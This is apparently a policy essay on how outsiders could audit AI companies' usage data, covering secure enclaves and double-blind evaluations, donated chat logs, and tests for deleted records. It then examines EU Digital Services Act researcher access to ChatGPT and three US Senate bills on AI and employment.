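*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology, finance and law were over-represented on LinkedIn by a factor of two to three compared with American employment, and takes this as proof that the method can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. But software engineers and lawyers may post on LinkedIn more than bricklayers do. Finding bias in the algorithm would require comparing the posts it promoted with the posts it could have promoted.

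Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but that the mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. Code that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data, and the researchers needed more queries to find out why. The Stanford team had a similar problem with its WildChat tests. A team with a strict privacy budget could use much of it finding out what the data looks like.

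Remote analysis would still have been a large improvement on Anthropic's pilot. An outside team could have run a classifier from another company on the conversations Claude had labelled, and taken away only a small table of how often the two agreed. If Claude labelled 45% of conversations as automation and the other model labelled 60% that way, readers would learn how much the finding depends on the classifier. To find out which model was right, people would have to read some conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to it.

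The UK case study's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight is too strong for chat logs. A count of recommended videos reveals little, but code that returns the most common phrases in a set of conversations could return somebody's name. The company would have to review each program carefully or allow only counts with random noise added. Beers and Toner claim more cautiously that companies can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses, and they point out that in the trials so far the companies could refuse any question.

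Most accounts of these trials come from people with some stake in them. Nearly all of Wagh's co-authors work for OpenMined. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000 to the research, according to OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google, Meta and Twitter for early funding and support, along with the Georgetown University centre where Beers and Toner worked. OpenMined publishes its code, so other programmers can check how the software works, but not how LinkedIn prepared its data.

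### Proving which program ran

A researcher who uses remote analysis has to trust that the company ran the code she sent. A secure enclave can remove most of the need for that trust. It is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. The explanation in Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, comes down to four steps:

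1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The chip signs the hash, and the auditor compares it with the hash of the code she approved. This check is called attestation.
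4. If the two match, both sides send in their encrypted data, the program runs, and only the agreed results come out.

The company running the computer could cheat only with help from the chip's manufacturer or by exploiting a flaw in the hardware. Researchers have found such flaws in earlier enclaves.

AI developers have tried enclaves on models, but these trials have not yet included usage data. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, tested the idea with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. Neither side had any secrets at stake, so the pilot tested the procedure more than the enclave's ability to protect confidential information.

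In a 2026 trial with real confidential material, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, for outside testing. AVERI, a research institute whose staff include Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, tested it with unpublished prompts on subjects such as self-harm and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and that Google couldn't see the prompts. Hiding the prompts from the developer would have helped with the FrontierMath benchmark, where OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

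Trask and colleagues plainly report gaps in the protection, although half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Running Gemini on open-source code alone would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the company that runs the machine, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. A later trial could fix most of these weaknesses by using another company's cloud and verification service.

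The same design could work for chat logs. A developer would load its conversations into an enclave and an outside team would load its classifier. The team could keep its categories secret until the analysis was over, so the developer couldn't prepare the data to suit them. If the program also recorded a hash of the log file, the certificate would show which program had run on which file. But the certificate would still be valid if the developer had deleted 10,000 embarrassing conversations before loading the file.

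Companies already use enclaves to study usage data for their own purposes. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes combining data from users' devices without exposing any individual's contribution, with applications in Google's keyboard and voice recorder. The technology is therefore probably not the main obstacle to outside audits. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives AI's effect on workforce productivity as one possible subject.

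Zero-knowledge proofs could provide a similar assurance through mathematics alone, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker. A company could prove that a given program produces a published count from a file with a given hash, without revealing the file. The drawback is the computation the proof requires, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls "prohibitive" compared with an enclave. Proving that someone added up labels correctly takes much less computation than proving that a large language model assigned each label, but the labels most need checking.

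Another cryptographic method would let rival companies publish a combined figure when none of them wants to publish its own. Suppose a company has 700 users in crisis. It splits the number into three random-looking parts, such as 5,210, −9,480 and 4,970, and sends each to a different server. Its rivals do the same. Each server adds up the parts it holds, and the three sums together give the industry total, but no server has enough information to reveal any company's number. Wagh and colleagues used this method to compute an average sleep score for 1,000 participants in about a minute. If a company submitted a false number, the servers would still include it in the total.

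Attestation could also help with a different kind of substitution, in which a company has one model audited and gives customers another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in an enclave and publishing the signed results in a register, so that users can check that they are talking to the model that passed. The model would also have to run in an enclave when it serves customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's nor Amazon's main API service for AI models offers customers this kind of proof.

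### Collecting conversations without the company

Researchers can avoid depending on a company's records by asking users to donate their conversations. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) describes several ways to do this. Users can download their history and pass it on, which European and Californian law gives them some right to do. A company can build a connection through which users share their chats, though the company then decides what data it includes. Users can also install a browser extension that copies what appears on their screen, as volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory did to collect Facebook advertisements.

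Donation protects privacy mainly through consent. Donors are self-selected, and often have to find an export option buried in a menu. Samples vary widely in size. Moore and colleagues had the logs of 19 people, chosen because they had come to harm. A collection from ShareGPT, a site where people post conversations with ChatGPT, contained nearly 100,000 conversations, but people tend to post the ones they find funny or impressive, and few would post a routine request such as rewording an email to their landlord.

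WildChat collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people usually had to pay for, in exchange for permission to record the chats. The researchers ran the website and recorded everything that passed through it, so OpenAI had no opportunity to remove anything. In that respect, WildChat is more trustworthy than a company's own release. But its users found it on a site popular with programmers, wanted something for free and knew that researchers were recording them. Someone with a confidential contract to check would probably have gone elsewhere. A bigger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't correct this bias.

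A browser panel could reduce the bias. A survey firm would invite a random sample of the population and pay those who agreed to install an extension. It could then compare the panel's age, job and income with the country's and give more weight to underrepresented groups. The firm would also know each person's occupation, which developers usually have to infer with classifiers, so a panel would suit research on jobs well.

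It would work poorly for research on rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a panel of 10,000 ChatGPT users would include about seven of them, and people in that state may be less likely to join. Browser extensions also miss conversations in phone apps, which Nicholas notes are much harder to record. Companies often redesign their websites, so a research team needs programmers to keep the extension working.

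### Testing whether the records are complete

Beers and Toner mention that future versions of OpenMined's system could include tools to stop companies from deleting logs or swapping models. Until such tools exist, an auditor would need other ways to detect missing records, such as checking for conversations that users had separately donated. The company would first publish a hash of the dataset it planned to supply, so that it couldn't change the data unnoticed. The auditor would then search the dataset for the donated conversations.

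If the company had dropped 1% of conversations at random, an auditor searching its data for 300 independently donated conversations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a company with something to hide would choose what to delete. Suppose it removed only the 0.07% of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. An auditor who collected one conversation history from each of 300 ordinary donors would have only about a 19% chance of including any of those users.

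To detect selective deletion, the auditor could plant conversations. Her team would open ordinary accounts, act out the kinds of exchange that a company might prefer to leave out, and later check whether these appeared in the data. If the company had removed even a tenth of such conversations, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 planted ones was missing (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The accounts would have to look real, or the company could spot the planted conversations and keep them while deleting others. Pretending to be in crisis could also take up the time of staff who are supposed to help people who really are.

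Neither test would work well if the dataset left out an entire group of customers for a reason the company had never mentioned. Giglietto discovered Facebook's missing users by comparing two sets of Facebook's own figures, and an auditor could do the same more systematically. For business customers, she could compare the number of tokens in the dataset with the number the company billed for. For consumers, she could compare the number of users in the dataset with the weekly user count the company gives investors. The company would find it hard to shrink all of these figures together, because it wants its revenue and audience to look large even though it may want its record of harmful conversations to look small.

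Some gaps in the dataset would be legitimate. Users delete chats, companies keep data for different lengths of time, and some business customers pay for a service that keeps no records. The auditor would therefore need a list of every group left out, with its size and the reason. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and the dataset covered 900 million, OpenAI should be able to account for the other 300 million.

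Companies could also make later deletions visible by publishing a hash of each day's new records at midnight. An employee could still remove a conversation after a lawsuit or a critical news story, but the remaining records would no longer match the hash. The system would need a separate hash for each conversation, so that a user's own deletion didn't make the whole day's records look suspicious. A company could still leave out conversations before midnight, but it would have to decide what to hide before knowing what researchers would ask.

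Many of these checks carry legal risks for researchers. Planted accounts may break a company's terms of service, and Nicholas says that copying data from websites is in a "legal gray zone", even with users' permission. He warns that researchers may abandon a project because they can't afford to defend themselves, even against a frivolous lawsuit. Beers and Toner want a legal safe harbour that would protect auditors from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies probably need one too, since the data they open up could be used against them in court.

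Such protection would need conditions, because Cambridge Analytica also got its data through an academic. The conditions could require researchers to get users' consent, publish their collection software and let independent security experts examine it.

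## Laws on access to developers' data

A legal right to a company's data lets researchers study the company without planting accounts or copying web pages. The European Union created such a right in the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under the law's strictest rules. In the United States, three Senate bills would provide for collecting data on AI and jobs, but none had become law by early December 2026.

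### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they create, undergo a yearly outside audit, keep a public archive of their advertisements, and give researchers access to data. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that the companies choose their own auditors. The audits therefore share a weakness with safety tests that developers pay for.

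The companies also supply the user numbers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson had earlier confirmed that its EU figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI was so far above the threshold that how it counted users hardly mattered. But Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, declared 46.6 million, and a company that close to the threshold could avoid the extra duties by defining a user slightly more strictly.

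The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI did not contest the label. The alternative was to call it a platform, like Facebook. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that platform law shields companies from liability for what their users post. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content.

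The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows companies four months from notification to meet their new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December. PPC Land, which gives the end of December, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, which gives January 2027, are therefore describing the same deadline. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is a month early. In early December, OpenAI did not yet have to give anyone data under these rules.

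### How a researcher gets private data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, gives researchers separate routes to a company's private data and to data that is already public. For private data, a researcher needs approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the law in each EU country. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision about ChatGPT data.

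To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work, be able to keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The applicant must also show that the data is needed to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or to assess what the company has done about one. Approval covers only the project described in the application.

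A professor with a grant from OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange would probably struggle to meet the independence condition for a study of ChatGPT. Researchers don't need a university post, though. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

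The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the company's country or to the one in her own, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. If the company's coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the method of access. Article 40 and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, set these time limits:

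| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Company | 15 days |
| Rule on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Company and coordinator | Up to 40 working days |

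If every step took the maximum time allowed, the process would last about 33 weeks, not counting extensions or court cases. A researcher who applied in early January 2027 might get her data at the end of August, and OpenAI could have replaced the model she wanted to study by then. She could still examine that model's conversations if OpenAI had kept them.

### What a company can contest

A company can ask for changes only if it has no access to the data, or if handing them over would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative at the same time. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations can change how a researcher gets access but don't automatically justify a refusal. The coordinator can decline to take part in mediation, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

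Article 40 gives the company no right to review the researcher's paper. OpenAI's Exchange, by contrast, coordinates publication with its researchers to ensure "appropriate context". Under Article 40, a coordinator may still consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement when setting the terms of access, so vetted researchers won't always be free to publish every detail.

The first ground for objecting gives companies a reason to keep less data. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for users in distress, so a researcher who asked for counts of them would have received nothing, although she could have asked for the conversations themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) reduces this problem by also requiring companies to assess risks at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

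Researchers also have to know what to ask for, as the academics in Meta's election project found. Under the Commission's rules, each company must publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and its contents depend partly on the risks the company has identified in its own assessments, but researchers may ask for data it doesn't list.

The rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw, records of changes to moderation systems, and results from testing new features on some users before launch. If OpenAI had given break reminders to a random half of heavy users and never published the results, a vetted researcher could request them. But Article 40 would not require the company to run such a test.

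Companies must also supply documentation, such as codebooks and changelogs, and can't restrict the software researchers use beyond the coordinator's terms. A vetted team could therefore run a second classifier on the original conversations, in a secure computing environment if necessary. The Stanford team could not do this in Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic has no such duty for Claude, because ChatGPT is the only AI chatbot the Commission has designated so far.

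The coordinator publishes an overview of every request, listing the topic, the company and the data sought. Like a register of drug trials, this gives outsiders a list of studies that should eventually produce results.

### The separate right to public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that anyone can already see on the service. Researchers apply directly to the company, without a coordinator's approval, and don't have to belong to a research organisation, so many non-profit groups qualify. Researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study a systemic risk. The company must respond without undue delay and provide real-time data where technically possible.

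This right is useful for studying social media, where posts are public and companies such as Meta and X had closed or restricted the tools that researchers used to collect them. It will be much less useful for studying ChatGPT, since most conversations are private.

Researchers could learn more from the public archive of advertisements. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August, a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish the hints for each advertisement, because they would show whether a company can ask to appear beside a user's description of their symptoms. She thinks OpenAI may resist because the law refers to advertisements aimed at particular groups of people, and a topic of conversation is arguably not a group.

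### Chats without a web search

Lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers ChatGPT conversations in which it doesn't search the web. Stan, citing a report in Politico, describes the designation as narrow enough to leave most conversation outside the law. On this reading, the Act would apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but might not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata had already objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*

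Vermeulen and Lemoine argue for a wider reading. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the Act requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", which could include the chat function. In its announcement, the Commission similarly describes its investigative powers as extending to related systems "where applicable". The matter is still open, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* treats it as such.

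The wider reading seems more practical. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and its answer can draw on everything the user has said in the conversation. An auditor could hardly judge a search answer about antidepressants without reading the user's earlier messages about their mood. A narrow reading would also let OpenAI change how much of ChatGPT the law covers by making the model search more or less often.

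Limiting access to conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web would also distort research. Suppose 1% of all ChatGPT conversations involve distress, and ChatGPT searches the web in 10% of those but in 40% of the rest. A researcher who could see only conversations with a search would find distress in about 0.25% of them, a quarter of the true share. She could correct the estimate only if OpenAI told her how often ChatGPT searches in each kind of conversation.

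As of February 2026, no court had ruled on how the Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine applies to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, may have to interpret the definition before any court does, if a researcher requests chatbot conversations that contain no search.

### Whether jobs count as a systemic risk

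The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists the systemic risks that researchers may study:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of children
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

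OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis fall under the last of these. A vetted researcher could ask for the detector's labels, the clinicians' labels for the same conversations, and a random sample of conversations the detector had not flagged. She could then calculate the error rates that OpenAI left out of its announcement. Conversations about suicide are among the most sensitive data a company holds, so the coordinator would probably require her to work in a secure environment and let her take away only totals.

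A labour economist might still qualify, even though employment is not on the list. The Act covers risks from a service's design and from "the use made of" it, which includes an employer's use of ChatGPT to replace staff. The list of fundamental rights begins with "in particular", which suggests that others count, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to work and protection against unjustified dismissal. But these rights don't guarantee anyone a job, and a coordinator could reasonably reply that a lawful redundancy violates neither right.

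A researcher would have a better chance of getting data to study discrimination, such as whether ChatGPT suggests lower salaries to women than to men who describe the same qualifications. An economist studying whether ChatGPT reduces the hiring of graduates would have a much harder case to make. Even if she succeeded, she would probably get only ChatGPT's records, because the Commission designated ChatGPT but not OpenAI's API, where much of the automation may happen.

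### How the EU has enforced the law

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. PPC Land mentions failures in X's archive of advertisements and "other breaches". The other breaches included X's failure to give researchers access to public data, which the Commission had alleged in preliminary findings in July 2024. The fine came 17 months after those findings, long enough for an election campaign to begin and end without outside scrutiny.

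The Commission has pursued other companies over researchers' access to data. In June 2025 it made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress legally binding, including some on researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. These findings don't establish a breach, and the companies can respond to them.

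The Commission has since imposed larger fines over other matters. In May 2026, it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, about two years after designating it. It fined AliExpress €550 million in July. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so OpenAI has good reason to take the law seriously. However, the Temu case suggests that a fine could come long after the violation.

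All these findings about researchers' access concern public data. Researchers could not apply for private data until 29 October 2025. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of that year and that applicants had withdrawn six. That is a poor start, but eight applications in about two months are too few to show whether the process works, and some applicants may have withdrawn to correct mistakes in an unfamiliar procedure.

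The authorities that enforce these laws have interests of their own. Verfassungsblog notes that the Commission is a political body as well as the main enforcer, and that the American government has threatened trade measures over EU technology rules and imposed visa bans on officials who worked on them. The Commission could therefore go easy on an American company to protect a trade negotiation, or be harsh to show that it hasn't given in. Ireland's regulator is independent of its government, but the country benefits from the many technology companies that have their European headquarters there. Neither interest shows that a decision is wrong, but both are reasons for the authorities to explain their decisions publicly.

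### Three American bills

The Senate bills differ mainly in who would supply the data. The Workforce Transparency Act would let AI developers and their business customers report voluntarily. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require employers to report. The AI DATA Act would rely on government surveys.

| Bill | Who supplies the data | Compulsory for companies? | What the data could show |
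|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI developers and business customers | No | What people use AI for |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers | Yes | Job changes that employers attribute to AI |
| AI DATA Act | People or firms answering government surveys | No separate company reports | AI use and work across a wider population |

Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the voluntary bill on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Warner and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced the compulsory bill for employers in November 2025. All three bills remain proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

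Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the voluntary bill. Their support is weak evidence that they would disclose unwelcome data, because the bill doesn't require them to disclose anything. The bill could still be useful, because a government database might give Google a reason to start sharing task-level data for Gemini.

### What the voluntary bill would collect and protect

Under the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a company could send the Labor Department counts of how people use its AI, grouped by broad type of task, such as writing, coding, research or translation. It could break these down by place, adult age group and time. The newest data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would publish a database and report to Congress once a year.

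The department would also issue guidance on standard categories within 180 days. The guidance would be non-binding, but it could be the bill's most useful part, because OpenAI's "doing" and Anthropic's "automation" currently describe different things.

The confidentiality rules would bar companies from submitting personal data, trade secrets, performance data about particular employers or customers, and anything that their contracts prohibit them from disclosing or their own policies promise to protect. These rules would protect customers, but they would also let a company report less by adding broader confidentiality terms to its contracts. Data on business use, which at Anthropic is more automated than consumer use, would be the most likely to be left out.

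The department could not attribute published data to any participating company. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total, so the department might have to withhold the total as well. Combining the data would also prevent comparisons between companies, like the one Bick and colleagues made.

Under the bill, the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act, which gives access to many government records, to obtain what a company had submitted. Federal agencies could not draw an adverse inference from a company's refusal to take part. This is fair in one sense, because companies would not be free to refuse if agencies could penalise them for it. But if a company stopped reporting just as its product spread through call centres, a regulator might reasonably wonder why, and the bill would forbid the regulator to hold that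 decision against the company.

The bill is less detailed on how agencies may use data from companies that take part. It includes no general promise that regulators won't use the data in an investigation, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to take part.

If a company knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data, the Labor Department could ask a court for an order against it. The bill sets no fine. It also gives nobody the power to inspect the underlying conversations, so the department would have trouble detecting a misrepresentation.

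The bill's opening findings state that AI's most immediate effects are on tasks and skills "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations". This may well be true, but it is odd for Congress to assert it in a law meant to investigate the question. If the claim is wrong, task counts alone could not show that.

### How voluntary reporting can bias a total

Accurate reports from only some companies can produce a misleading national figure. Suppose four developers together handle 100 million work conversations a week, and the government wants to know what share is about coding.

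| Developer | Conversations (millions) | Share about coding | Coding conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| B | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| C | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| D | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 29% | 29 |

A and B mostly serve consumers and agree to report. C and D sell coding agents to businesses and do not, perhaps because their contracts are strict. The national figure is then 10 million out of 70 million, or about 14%. This is half the true share, even though neither A nor B reported anything false.

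The error doesn't shrink as the reporting companies grow, unless their customers become more like other companies' customers. An analyst could correct it by giving more weight to companies like C and D, but only if at least one such company reported and she could tell which data came from it. The bill's ban on attribution would make it difficult for anyone outside the department to identify the source.

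Voluntary reporting can also create a false trend. If C joins in the second year, coding makes up 22 million of the 90 million total, or about 24% of use. It seems to have risen from 14%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The department could avoid this by publishing a separate trend for companies that reported in both years and stating how much of the market they cover.

A law requiring developers to provide data would stop them from opting out, but it would not remove every source of bias. Congress would still have to decide whether to count conversations, users or tokens, and whether to include business customers. Inspectors would also need a way to check whether any conversations were missing from the records.

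### Objections to compulsory access and reporting

Companies object that outside access puts users' privacy at risk. The objection is strongest for conversations, so the EU decides case by case how a researcher may see them. National statistics require far less detail. A labour department can learn how many people use AI for translation without reading anyone's messages, and it can add noise to small counts to protect individuals' privacy.

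Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a company's detailed usage data can reveal which products are growing and which customers it might lose. A delay like the bill's 91 days would help, and so would publishing the data in broad categories. The European rules are better balanced on this point than the American bill, because in Ireland the regulator would decide whether a trade secret justifies different terms, while under the bill a company could settle the question in advance through its contracts.

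Complying with the Digital Services Act can be expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million (CCIA Research Center) to €260 million a year (Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). The CCIA's estimate is the lower one, even though it is a technology trade association with a reason to emphasise the cost. Both estimates cover the whole law, not just researchers' access to data. Small companies avoid most of this cost because they fall below the law's threshold of 45 million users, but Verfassungsblog warns that high costs could deter newcomers and protect companies that are already large.

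The best objection to the compulsory American bill is that employers often can't say whether AI caused a layoff. If an insurer buys an AI system, loses a large client, and cuts 100 claims clerks in the same quarter, its managers could honestly report that AI accounted for none of the cuts or for most of them. They also have reasons to slant their answer, since blaming AI may sound more modern to investors than admitting to lost business, and denying its role may avoid a dispute with a union. Fines for false reports would not help much, because nobody could prove which number was right.

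Supporters can rightly reply that even an imperfect compulsory count would include companies that would never volunteer. But the count would mix AI's effects with changes in how managers explain layoffs. If newspapers started to criticise companies for AI layoffs, the reported number could fall even though no jobs had been saved.

Government surveys avoid some of these problems because statisticians can choose a representative sample and ask everyone the same questions. But these surveys still have the usual weaknesses of surveys about AI, such as relying on people's memories and recording little about how a firm uses AI.

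Asking employers for facts and leaving the explanation to economists would be more reliable. An insurer, for example, would report how many claims clerks it employed and hired each quarter, their ages, and when it introduced its AI system. Economists could then compare it with similar insurers that introduced such a system later. American employers already report wages to state governments for unemployment insurance, so adding occupations to those reports would probably cost less than building a new reporting system. The form would need a strict definition of "introduced", such as the first month in which AI settled at least a tenth of claims without a clerk.
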